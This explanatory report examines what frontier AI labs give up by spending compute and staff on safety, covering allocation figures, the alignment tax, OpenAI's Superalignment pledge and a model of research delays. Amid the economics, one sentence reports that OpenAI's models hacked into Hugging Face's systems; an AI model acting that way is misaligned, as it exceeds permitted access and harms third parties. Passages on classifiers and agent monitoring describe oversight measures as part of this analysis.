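# The opportunity cost of safety spending at frontier AI labs

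## What a lab gives up when it spends on safety

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Each has limited computing power, staff and time, and uses part of them for safety work, which includes the research, testing, monitoring and security meant to make models less likely to cause harm. Chips and researchers in use for safety work cannot at the same time help train a stronger model or serve customers. The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative given up. For safety work, this is hard to measure, partly because people disagree about what has been lost and who has lost it.

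### Compute and its three uses

Compute is the processing capacity of the chips a lab owns or rents. People count it in chips, arithmetic operations or dollars. Training a model takes a vast number of operations, which adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights) until it performs well. Running the finished model, called inference, takes further operations each time somebody uses it.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models the economics of a single lab and divides its compute into three uses. Capability research trains stronger models and tests better methods. Safety research makes those models less likely to cause harm. The third use is inference for customers, who pay to have questions answered or code written. Labs also run models for their own staff, and this use counts toward whichever of the three purposes it serves.

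Anthropic's biggest operating expense is compute, which cost it $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 against revenue of $11.6 billion, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. The figures come from the company's own prospectus for its initial public offering.

Even at that level of spending, labs have to ration compute. Anthropic wrote in the same prospectus that customer demand exceeds the compute it has, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described years of scarcity in Kim's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* and said that the company's most intense conversations are about who gets compute. He told Big Technology, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that those decisions get more painful over time.

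A lab cannot quickly fix a compute shortage by buying more. Anthropic links its 2026 revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and when demand exceeds that capacity, it turns to short-term compute, which typically costs more per unit. Three of its main suppliers (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) also compete with it and may put their own needs first. The Indian Express explained in *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) that ordering far ahead is risky because the lab must commit before it knows how much its customers will use. Forlini puts Anthropic's commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion. A New York Times tally that The Indian Express cites reaches $807 billion because it includes deals whose final cost depends on conditions such as how much capacity suppliers deliver.

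Over a few months, a lab's stock of compute is close to fixed, so using more for one purpose leaves less for others. Over several years, a lab that plans ahead can order extra chips for safety research, and it then gives up whatever else the money would have bought.

Chips are also not perfectly interchangeable, and the harder they are to move between jobs, the less a lab gives up by leaving them on safety research. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. But he also notes the company's warning that, if its needs change, it may be left with infrastructure poorly suited to them. For example, capacity built for training might work badly for serving customers.

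### Opportunity cost in a small example

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for capability research, 5 for safety research and 45 for customers. Gan assumes this split in his model, though one lab's accounts suggest a smaller share for customers. If the lab doubles its safety compute without adding to the total, it must take the five extra units from capability research or customers.

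| | Capability research | Safety research | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting split | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Five units from customers | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Five units from capability research | 45 | 10 | 45 |

In Gan's model, taking the units of compute from serving customers cuts service capacity by 11 percent but does not delay stronger models. Taking them from capability research cuts that research's compute by 10 percent, so customers keep today's service but get better models later.

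The opportunity cost of safety spending is the value of what the same resources would have produced elsewhere. The percentages describe only inputs, and a 10 percent cut in research compute does not necessarily slow research by 10 percent. The lab's bill for the chips doesn't measure that value either, because five units cost the same to rent whatever they are used for. According to Tom's Hardware's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, or nearly seven dollars of revenue for each dollar of serving cost. If the company had moved a dollar of that capacity to safety research, it could have lost several dollars of sales.

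That ratio is only a rough guide. It is an average, and the next customer may bring in less revenue than the typical one. Part of the revenue is also a return on earlier research, without which nobody would pay for the model. But customers presumably value the service at more than its price, so lost revenue understates what they lose.

If a lab had balanced its uses perfectly, it would hardly matter where the five units came from. The last unit in research would be worth exactly as much as the last unit serving customers, so the lab would lose about the same value by taking a few from either. Real labs can't observe those values directly, and the benefits of research come later, which may be why the arguments Brockman describes are so heated.

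A lab may also recover some of the cost, because safety work can make models more capable as a by-product. This is known as a capability spillover, and it makes the net cost less than five units. Spillovers also make safety spending harder to measure. Gan points out that safety research is hard to tell from capability research, so a lab that reports ten units of safety work may be including some capability research in that figure.

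The same reasoning applies to researchers, who take their skills and attention with them when they move from making models stronger to making them safer. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's (2026) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reads Anthropic's recent announcements as including such a move for a significant number of researchers. Most of the literature counts compute, which is easier to measure.

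### Five forms of diversion

Labs divert resources to safety, or outsiders ask them to, in five main ways. One is moving compute into safety research.

- Research compute: the lab loses experiments and training runs, or its customers lose service, when chips go to safety research.
- Checks on the model: users lose some speed or ability, and the lab pays for extra computation, when it tests a model, monitors it in use or trains it to refuse certain requests.
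- Delay: everyone who would have used a model waits for it, and the lab loses part of its lead, when training or release starts later than it could.
- Restricted access: people outside a chosen group lose the use of a finished model, and the lab loses the revenue they would have brought.
- Transfers to others: the lab loses whatever it would have done with compute or profits that it hands to outside researchers, the public or other companies, while the recipients gain the use of them.

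Anthropic provides recent examples of both delay and restricted access. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a training delay on 30 November 2026. The company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei says the delay was meant to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. A lab can use its chips for other work during such a delay, so it loses mostly time.

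Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back Mythos, the restricted model, from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote more generally that the company had at many points given up revenue or lead for the sake of its mission. He gave no sum in either statement, and he has an interest in appearing careful. Tech Trenches also fairly objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, so outsiders can't check that it moved.

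### Three meanings of "total progress"

People who say that safety work slows progress may mean any of three kinds of progress. The narrowest is improvement in one lab's best model. The second is improvement in the frontier, meaning the best model from any lab. The broadest is growth in what society gets from AI, meaning either the goods and services people produce with it or, more broadly, their welfare, which also includes health, security and the risk of disaster.

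Anthropic's delay pushes back its own next model by at least six weeks. The effect on the frontier depends on the competition. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival releases an equally strong model in the meantime, the frontier may hardly move. If Anthropic were far ahead, the frontier would slip by nearly the whole delay. Society loses what people would have done with the model during those weeks, but gains to the extent that better security prevents a theft or an accident. Much of the harm from either would fall on people who had no part in the decision. Economists call this an externality, and neither the lab's revenue nor tests of the model's ability reflect it.

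Formal models also differ in which total they track. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, describe labs that buy compute and divide it between safety and performance in a race for a single prize. A lab's chance of winning is its performance divided by the summed performance of all the labs:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}$$

Suppose two equal labs each have a 50 percent chance of winning the prize. If one moves compute into safety and its performance drops by 5 percent while the other changes nothing, the first lab's chance falls to 48.7 percent and its rival's rises to 51.3 percent. The prize has the same value whoever wins it, so the expected total changes only because the extra safety spending lowers the risk of disaster. Slower progress does society no harm in this model, because the prize does not grow with performance.

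Gan's model, by contrast, has one lab and represents competition as a deadline rather than a rival that reacts. It adds up the services that customers lose, so slower research counts as a loss, which Gan weighs against a lower probability of catastrophe. Anyone citing either model on the opportunity cost of safety should specify which total they mean.

### The comparison with taxation

On one view, safety spending works like a tax. A lab left alone puts each unit of compute where it expects the most output, so any rule or promise that moves compute elsewhere reduces the total by putting it to a use the lab considers less productive. The loss compounds because a stronger model speeds up research on the next one and revenue pays for more chips. Economists similarly say that taxes lead people to work, invest or trade less, which causes a loss beyond the revenue raised (the deadweight loss).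 The worry also appears in research on AI races. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Han and others in which taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can both reduce risk, but only the taxes can cut innovation below its best level. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

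According to Wiktionary, the first recorded use of the phrase "alignment tax" is in a talk by the researcher Paul Christiano on 29 August 2019 at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement. Christiano's post *AI alignment landscape* also places the talk at EA Global 2019, though some references date it to 2020. In the talk, he described a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and an AI that is competent, and he credited the idea to the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had published a version of it in February 2017, under a title that expresses the cost as time, "Aligning an AGI adds significant development time" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). That page is on the reading list in the EA Forum's entry *alignment tax*.

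In current usage, the alignment tax, or safety tax, is the performance, time or money lost by making a model safe rather than building an equally advanced unsafe one. LessWrong's entry *alignment tax* cautions that the word "tax" can mislead, since the term also covers developer time, extra compute and weaker performance, not only money. The entry describes a range from no tax, where an aligned model performs just as well and there is no reason to deploy an unaligned one, to the maximum tax, where a model loses all of its performance when it is aligned.

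Jensen and colleagues turn the idea into a formula. A lab's safety *s*, which they define as the odds that it does not cause a disaster, depends on the compute it spends on safety and on how well its system performs:

$$s = A\,X_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta}$$

Here *X*ₛ is safety compute, *p* is performance, *A* is a constant, and *α* sets how strongly safety responds to compute. The size of the tax depends on *θ*. If *θ* is 1, a system that performs twice as well has half the odds of staying safe for the same safety compute, so the lab must spend more on safety to keep the odds the same. If *θ* is zero, better performance does not make safety harder. *θ* can also be negative, as it might be where only safe products sell; the paper's example is the self-driving car. These are assumptions about how safety behaves, and the paper does not measure *θ* for any real system.

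The EA Forum entry describes two responses to an alignment tax. Developers can be persuaded to accept it, or it can be reduced by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or by making existing ones easier to align. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, alignment researcher Jan Leike gives a reason to reduce it. Companies in a highly competitive market cannot bear a significant tax, so an alignment method with a large tax may go unused however well it works.

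Leike separates performance taxes (the aligned model performs worse than an unaligned one), development taxes (researcher time, compute and payment for human feedback) and time-to-deployment taxes (the time needed to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one). These correspond fairly well to checks on the model, research compute and delay, respectively. Restricted access and transfers fit his list badly, since a lab can restrict access to a finished model or give away its profits without doing anything to align the model.

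## How frontier labs divide their compute, and how much goes to safety

What a lab gives up for safety depends on how it divides its compute, and labs publish little about this. Most of what outsiders know comes from press reports of the labs' budgets, a few figures on electrical power, and share prospectuses.

### Research and customers

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates how the largest labs divide their chips between research and inference. Research here covers everything a lab does to build its models, from small experiments to the largest training runs, and includes safety research.

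OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, according to the press figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Research took about three quarters of the money in 2024, an Epoch estimate that Gan cites, and about half in 2025. By these figures, spending on research compute still rose by some 60 percent, from about $5 billion to about $8 billion, while spending on inference rose from under $2 billion to about $8 billion.

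Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, and Gan cites an Epoch estimate that about 60 percent of that went to research. Gan checks this estimate against the financial statements in the company's October 2026 prospectus, calculating that compute for paying customers was at most 38 percent of compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users.

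| Lab and period | Share of compute spending | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 75% to research | Epoch estimate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% to research | Epoch estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60% to research | Epoch estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | at least 62% to uses other than paying customers | Gan's bound from the company's accounts |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 73% to uses other than paying customers | Gan's bound from the company's accounts |

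The two bounds include compute used by free users and staff as well as compute used for research, so they don't measure research's share alone. The 2025 bound is still consistent with Epoch's estimate for that year.

Accounting choices can change these research shares by as much as the gap between the two labs. Cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon also sell both companies' models. Anthropic pays for the compute used for those sales, so Epoch includes it in Anthropic's total. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the compute that Microsoft used to sell OpenAI's models, so Epoch leaves it out. Epoch's high estimate for that compute is a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet, and adding it would lower OpenAI's research share for 2025 from 50 to 40 percent. Sales through cloud providers used roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute, and excluding that compute would raise Anthropic's research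 share from 60 to about 67 percent.

Google DeepMind's compute is harder to estimate because the lab shares chips with Google's search, advertising and cloud businesses. Epoch estimates that DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 was equal in rated speed to about 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million. Epoch also sees weak evidence in Alphabet's accounts that research used on the order of one million H100-equivalents.

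Anthropic's prospectus calls the company "first and foremost a research lab", even though it is short of compute for customers. Gan also infers from this that Anthropic sells less inference than customers would buy so that it can keep compute for research. If so, it values a unit of research compute above the revenue that unit would earn from customers, and the lost revenue understates the opportunity cost of safety work that takes compute from research. That valuation includes the benefit of staying ahead of rivals, which is worth more to Anthropic than to anyone else. Contracts and unsuitable hardware may also prevent Anthropic from using some of its research compute to serve customers, in which case the split between research and inference is weaker evidence of what the company prefers.

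### Experiments and final training runs

Labs use less than half of their research compute for the final training runs of the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and that 9.6 percent of it went to those runs. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

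One company in one year could be an exception, so Denain and Wu also looked at MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that had disclosed their research compute when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. They estimated how many operations each company's models had taken to train and converted that into dollars, using assumed rental prices and chip utilization. Final runs came to 22.6 percent of MiniMax's $141 million in research compute spending and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million. A large part of MiniMax's figure depends on a rough estimate for its video models, and without them the share falls to about 12 percent.

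A frontier lab doesn't know which of its many plausible ideas will work at full scale, so it tests a lot of them before committing to an expensive run. Companies further behind can skip some of this testing by reading what the leaders publish or by training on the output of the leaders' models. That would explain MiniMax's higher share, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question.

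Their percentages are shares of spending. Chips tend to run closer to full capacity in a final run than in experiments, where they sit idle between jobs or while somebody fixes a bug. Suppose they average 30 percent of their rated speed in final runs and 15 percent in experiments. A lab that spends 10 percent of its research budget on final runs would then use them for about 18 percent of its computing operations.

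A lab could therefore give a tenth of its research compute to safety by dropping other experiments, without shrinking any final training run. How much progress it would lose depends on what those experiments would have found, so the compute share alone isn't enough to estimate the loss.

### Anthropic's safety share

Anthropic published the most detailed figures on safety in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Press reports disagreed about what the figures measured. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote for Bloomberg that 6 to 12 percent of the company's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. A reader could easily take that as a company-wide range.

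According to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, safety received about 6 percent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July, and 12 percent of the compute used for research carried out by AI itself. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) dates the week to 13–20 July and describes the 12 percent as a share of the research compute that AI agents directed. It gives alignment, interpretability (the study of how a model works inside) and evaluations as examples of safety work.

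Six percent is safety's share of all research compute, and 12 percent is its share of the research compute that agents directed. Neither is a share of Anthropic's total compute. Since safety's share was 12 percent where agents directed the research and 6 percent overall, it must have been below 6 percent in the rest. If agents had directed a quarter of the research compute, for example, safety's share of the remaining three quarters would have been 4 percent.

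If research takes 60 to 73 percent of total compute, 6 percent of research compute is 3.6 to 4.4 percent of the total. On the company's $5.6 billion compute bill for the second quarter of 2026, that would be about $200 million to $250 million for safety. This estimate combines a share measured in one week with shares of spending over longer periods, so it is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

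Gan assumes that safety gets 5 of the 55 units that go to research, or about 9 percent, which is 1.5 times the share Anthropic measured.

The measurement covers only one week, so a large training run would have lowered the safety share and a pause between runs would have raised it. Infobae also reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less compute than training huge models. Compute is therefore a poor measure of effort, because a safety team can have all the chips it wants and still account for a small share. Anthropic made the measurement itself, and it expects such numbers to change if labs agree to slow down together.

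### OpenAI's shift and its 20 percent pledge

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review in September 2026 that the company had moved 5 to 10 percent of its compute from training to safety. Unlike Anthropic's 6 percent, this figure measures a change, so we can't calculate OpenAI's total safety share without knowing how much compute it already used for safety.

It is also unclear whether Chen meant a share of total compute or of research compute. Assuming research still takes about half of OpenAI's compute, the company moved 10 to 20 percent of its research compute if he meant the total, or 2.5 to 5 percent of its total compute if he meant research. The opportunity cost depends on timing too. Ghaffary notes that OpenAI had recently paused some training after its models hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A pause leaves some chips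 without their planned work, so lending them to safety researchers during that time displaces little other work.

OpenAI made its best-known promise on safety compute in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the following four years.

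Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that Superalignment never received the promised compute and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Both of the team's leaders left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. In August 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the promise as at least 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team had received 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute.

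Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on how one reads the original sentence. The words "secured to date" base the promise on the compute OpenAI had in 2023, and its compute has grown enormously since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates OpenAI's compute at the end of each year, and the size of the pledge can be calculated from those estimates. The table uses OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023 as the base.

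| End of year | OpenAI's compute (H100-equivalents) | 20% of the 2023 stock as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 103,000 | 20% |
| 2024 | 386,000 | 5.3% |
| 2025 | 1,743,000 | 1.2% |

The stock grew about 17-fold in two years, so 20 percent of the original stock equals about 1.2 percent of the later one. The original figure is approximate. OpenAI probably had fewer chips running in July 2023 than in December, but it might also have counted chips it had ordered and not yet received.

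By the end of 2025, OpenAI could have met the literal terms of its pledge with little more than 1 percent of its compute. This does not excuse what happened to the Superalignment team, which lasted less than a year. If OpenAI had steadily provided a fifth of its 2023 compute, that would still have been about 5 percent of its total at the end of 2024, well above the 1 to 2 percent that The New Yorker reported. A share that low is consistent with the pledge only if OpenAI meant to deliver most of the compute in the later years, which the wording allows.

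Altman's version counts safety work anywhere in the company, which makes the promise easier to keep. But it also no longer ties the 20 percent to 2023, and that makes the promise far harder to keep, because 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025 is about 350,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 21,000 under the original wording.

If Chen meant 5 percent of OpenAI's total compute at the end of 2025, the shift would be about 87,000 H100-equivalents, four times the literal pledge. If he meant 5 percent of research compute, it would be about twice the pledge. The same shift would fall well short of Altman's version of the pledge unless OpenAI was already using a lot of compute for safety.

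### Safety staff

Epoch puts OpenAI's research and development expenses for 2025 at $19 billion, of which about $8 billion was compute. Measuring safety spending as a share of compute leaves out the rest, which covers costs such as staff and data.

Glass.ai, a firm that gathers data on companies from the web, counted 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 people at frontier labs, or a little over 3 percent. The labs objected to the count. Outsiders have to infer from public information what people work on, and job titles are a weak guide. An engineer who builds monitoring tools may have the same title as one who builds a chatbot, and many researchers split their time between safety and other work. An undercount therefore seems more likely than an overcount, although the labs also have an interest in a higher number.

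In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it was moving more than 100 staff to safety work. That is more than a quarter of the safety staff Glass.ai counted across all the labs it covered. Either the transfer was very large for the field or the count missed many people, or both.

A lab can switch chips from one program to another within the hour and switch them back the next day, but moving researchers is more disruptive. A researcher who changes fields leaves projects half finished and needs time to become useful in the new field, so the lab loses some output in both for a while. New safety researchers also need chips, so a lab that transfers people without compute will get less from them.

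### Why the figures are hard to compare

The first obstacle is deciding what counts as safety work. Every major lab runs checks on its models as well as doing research on them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes classifiers, programs that scan requests and answers in real time and block prohibited uses such as writing malware. Soni reports that the company also screens every action of the roughly 30,000 AI agents working on its main internal platform, which came to more than a billion decisions in August. A lab could reasonably count the compute for these checks either as safety spending or as part of the cost of serving customers or doing research.

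*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) includes an example, with hypothetical numbers, of how a lab might report its compute.

| Use | Share of total compute |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Classifiers that guard the models | 4% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

If all of the "other research" were safety research, the lab could accurately report that safety gets 4 percent of its total compute, or about 6 percent of its research compute, since research uses 68 percent of the total. If it also counted the classifiers as safety, it could accurately report 8 percent of the total.

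Even with an agreed definition, someone has to classify the work. Gan reports that Anthropic's 6 percent figure relies on "best-effort labels" for its sample week and that the company assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The accounts an auditor would need therefore do not yet exist. An agreement that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for independent auditors of the companies' controls but sets no amount of compute for safety research.

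*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that labs regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors verify the reports. Lifland wants this mainly because limits on AI research would otherwise be hard to enforce, since a lab could break them on chips that inspectors don't see. Hidden chips would also prevent auditors from confirming what share of a lab's compute goes to safety, because they wouldn't know the total. Anthropic has said that it will let outside evaluators monitor figures such as its safety share, which would be a start. Until labs' compute use is verified, enforcing the minimum safety share that several researchers have proposed would depend on trusting the labs' own figures.

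Even an honest lab with good records would have trouble separating safety compute from capability compute, because safety work can also improve capabilities. For example, developers can use a test that reveals dangerous skills to learn which skills to improve. According to Soni, Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it served both purposes equally, and it calls its figures conservative for that reason.

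Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, recommend a similar rule for any limit on capability research. They think the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect test, and they would rather count some harmless work as capability research than exempt real capability research. They worry that companies will rename their projects to get around a limit. A lab that wants credit for its safety spending has the same incentive to rename projects.

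The share of compute a lab reports as safety can depend more on how it counts mixed work than on how much safety work it does. A lab with 100 units of research compute might use 6 for work that is clearly about safety and 5 for work that serves safety and capabilities equally. It would report 6 percent under Anthropic's rule, which leaves out the mixed work, 8.5 percent if it counted half of that work as safety, and 11 percent if it counted all of it. The lab gives up the same amount of capability research in each case.

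## How much capability progress a shift of compute costs

Moving chips out of capability research slows that research, however a lab labels its safety work. Estimating the slowdown requires a rule that links research compute to the pace of research, which economists call a production function. Gan built one in a single-author working paper on whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research. In a footnote, he says that he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and that he checked all of the output himself. The formula is simple enough to check with a calculator, but the numbers he puts into it are assumptions.

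### Gan's production function

In words, the pace of research equals productivity times research compute raised to a power:

$$\dot F = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}$$

- *F* is capability, and the dot marks its rate of change per month. Gan measures it from 0, an AI that can take over the coding in AI research, to 1, an AI that outperforms top experts.
- *φ(F)* is the productivity of research. Researchers use their best current model to build the next one, so productivity rises with capability. Gan assumes that the same compute produces research ten times as fast at the endpoint as at the start.
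- *x* is capability research's share of the lab's total compute, and *K* is that total. Gan has the total double every six months, so a constant share is a growing number of chips.
- *ε* is the compute elasticity of research, the percentage by which the pace changes when research compute changes by one percent.

Gan sets *ε* to 1/2, which makes a lab's pace of progress proportional to the square root of its research compute. A lab that lost a tenth of that compute would keep √0.9, or about 95 percent, of its pace. If *ε* were 1, it would keep only 90 percent. The loss in pace is plausibly smaller than the cut in compute, because a lab short of chips can drop its least promising experiments first and still has all of its researchers.

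### From pace to months

Gan's lab puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research and reaches the endpoint in 18 months. Suppose it halves that share to 25 percent.

1. With *ε* at 1/2, the pace at any given capability and date falls to 1/√2, or 71 percent, of what it was.
2. Because compute doubles every six months, its square root doubles every twelve. The research capacity that the original lab has accumulated by month *t* is therefore proportional to 2^(*t*/12) − 1. By month 18 this comes to 1.83, which is what it takes to reach the endpoint.
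3. The slowed lab accumulates only 71 percent as much by any date, so it has to carry on until 2^(*t*/12) − 1 equals 1.83 × √2, or 2.59.
4. That happens in month 22.1, which is 4.1 months late.

If compute did not grow, the slowed lab would need √2 times as long and finish 7.5 months late. Growth shortens the delay because the slowed lab does its later work with more chips than the original lab had at the same stage.

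The productivity term drops out of the calculation. Both labs pass through the same levels of capability, and the original lab's 18 months already reflect how hard each level is to reach. The general formula for the finishing date needs only the original date *T*₀, the ratio of the new research share to the old, and the growth rate of compute *G*:

$$T = \frac{1}{\varepsilon G}\,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{e^{\varepsilon G T_0} - 1}{m}\right), \qquad m = \left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{\varepsilon}$$

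The table applies it to shifts of different sizes. The figures are delays in months, and those in brackets are the delays if compute does not grow. Gan requires *ε* to be below 1, so the last column is a limiting case.

| Share of total compute taken from capability research | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.08 (0.1) | 0.11 (0.2) | 0.15 (0.4) |
| 5 points | 0.4 (0.6) | 0.6 (1.0) | 0.8 (2.0) |
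| 10 points | 0.9 (1.2) | 1.3 (2.1) | 1.7 (4.5) |
| 25 points (half of research) | 2.9 (4.2) | 4.1 (7.5) | 5.4 (18) |

With *ε* at 1/2, moving the first percentage point of total compute out of research reduces capability progress by about three days. Each later point reduces it by more, because it is a larger fraction of the compute research has left. Once research is down to 25 percent of total compute, moving another point reduces progress by about a week. For the same reason, the loss is smaller at a lab that starts with a larger share of its compute in research. If that share is 70 percent, the first point reduces progress by 0.08 months rather than 0.11.

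The delay also depends less on *ε* than the immediate loss of pace does. Raising *ε* from 0.3 to 1 more than triples the immediate loss from a 10 percent cut in research compute but only about doubles the delay, because a lab whose research responds strongly to compute also gains more as its compute grows.

OpenAI's reported shift of 5 to 10 percent of its compute corresponds to the middle rows, if Mark Chen meant total compute and research uses about half of it. By Gan's formula, the shift would delay the company by 0.6 to 1.3 months over an 18-month path. If Anthropic doubled safety from 6 to 12 percent of its research compute, capability research would drop from 94 to 88 percent, and the delay would be about 0.4 months.

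These delays are estimates, not measurements. Gan takes the 18-month path from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and he assumes the 50 percent share. His doubling time for compute resembles the growth of Anthropic's compute spending between mid-2025 and mid-2026, which he calls a fast case. If compute doubled only once a year, halving the research share would cause a delay of 5.4 months instead of 4.1. The value of 1/2 for *ε* is also an assumption, and the hardest of these to check.

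### What is known about the elasticity

Budgets give a rough estimate of the elasticity of output with respect to compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard result about firms that minimise their costs. They buy each input until the last dollar spent on any of them adds the same output, and the elasticity of output with respect to an input then equals that input's share of spending. Compute's share of OpenAI's research and development expenses in 2025 implies an elasticity of about 0.42. The paper also cites an estimate by Cottier and others that attributes about a third of the cost of training models to researchers' salaries, which leaves at most two thirds for compute. Gan's value lies between the two.

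This method may err in either direction. It gives the elasticity of research effort, but a lab that doubles its effort may not double its pace, since some of the extra work will duplicate what others are doing. That would make *ε* lower. But labs that ration compute can't buy as much as they want at the price they pay, so the last chip is worth more to them than it costs, and the true elasticity is higher than the spending share. The method also assumes that a lab knows what its inputs are worth, when it can at best estimate this.

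Spending shares describe a lab's present mix of chips and people, but the progress lost after a large cut in compute also depends on whether researchers can make up for the missing chips, for example by choosing their experiments more carefully. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour, which measures how far labs change their mix of the two when relative prices change. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and people can replace chips fairly easily. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back the other.

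Compute and labour are substitutes in Whitfill and Wu's baseline model but complements in their second model, which accounts for the size of the most advanced models of the time. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

This disagreement matters little for small shifts. If *ε* is 1/2 before the cut and the number of researchers stays the same, the standard formula with a constant elasticity of substitution gives these losses of research effort.

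| Elasticity of substitution | Loss after a 10% cut in research compute | Loss after a 50% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 5.1% | 27% |
| 1 (equivalent to Gan's formula) | 5.1% | 29% |
| 0.5 (complements) | 5.3% | 33% |
| 0.2 (strong complements) | 5.7% | 41% |

The calculation depends on the starting value of *ε*. If compute and labour are strong complements and a shortage of chips already limits research, *ε* is close to 1 before the cut, and the last column of the earlier table applies. The calculation also assumes that the researchers stay in capability research. If a lab moves a tenth of its researchers to safety along with a tenth of its research compute, capability research loses a tenth of its effort.

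The argument for complements starts from the premise that a lab cannot run some experiments at a small scale. Some methods work in small models but fail in large ones, and others help only in large models, so a lab has to test them at close to the size it will use. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others in which better pretraining algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 at small scale. A lab that tested only small models would presumably miss part of the larger gain.

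This also affects how much relief a lab gets from growth in its compute. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the compute used to train frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the total number of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If experiments have to keep up with the size of the frontier models, a lab can't run more of them each year even though it has many more chips. In that case the bracketed figures in the delay table are the better guide, and a 10-point shift delays progress by 2.1 months rather than 1.3 at an *ε* of 1/2. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether experiments need more compute as training compute grows.

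Large experiments do not by themselves raise *ε* to 1, though. A lab that has enough compute for nine of them instead of ten will drop the one it expects least from. It would lose a full tenth of its progress only if it could not tell beforehand which experiments were promising.

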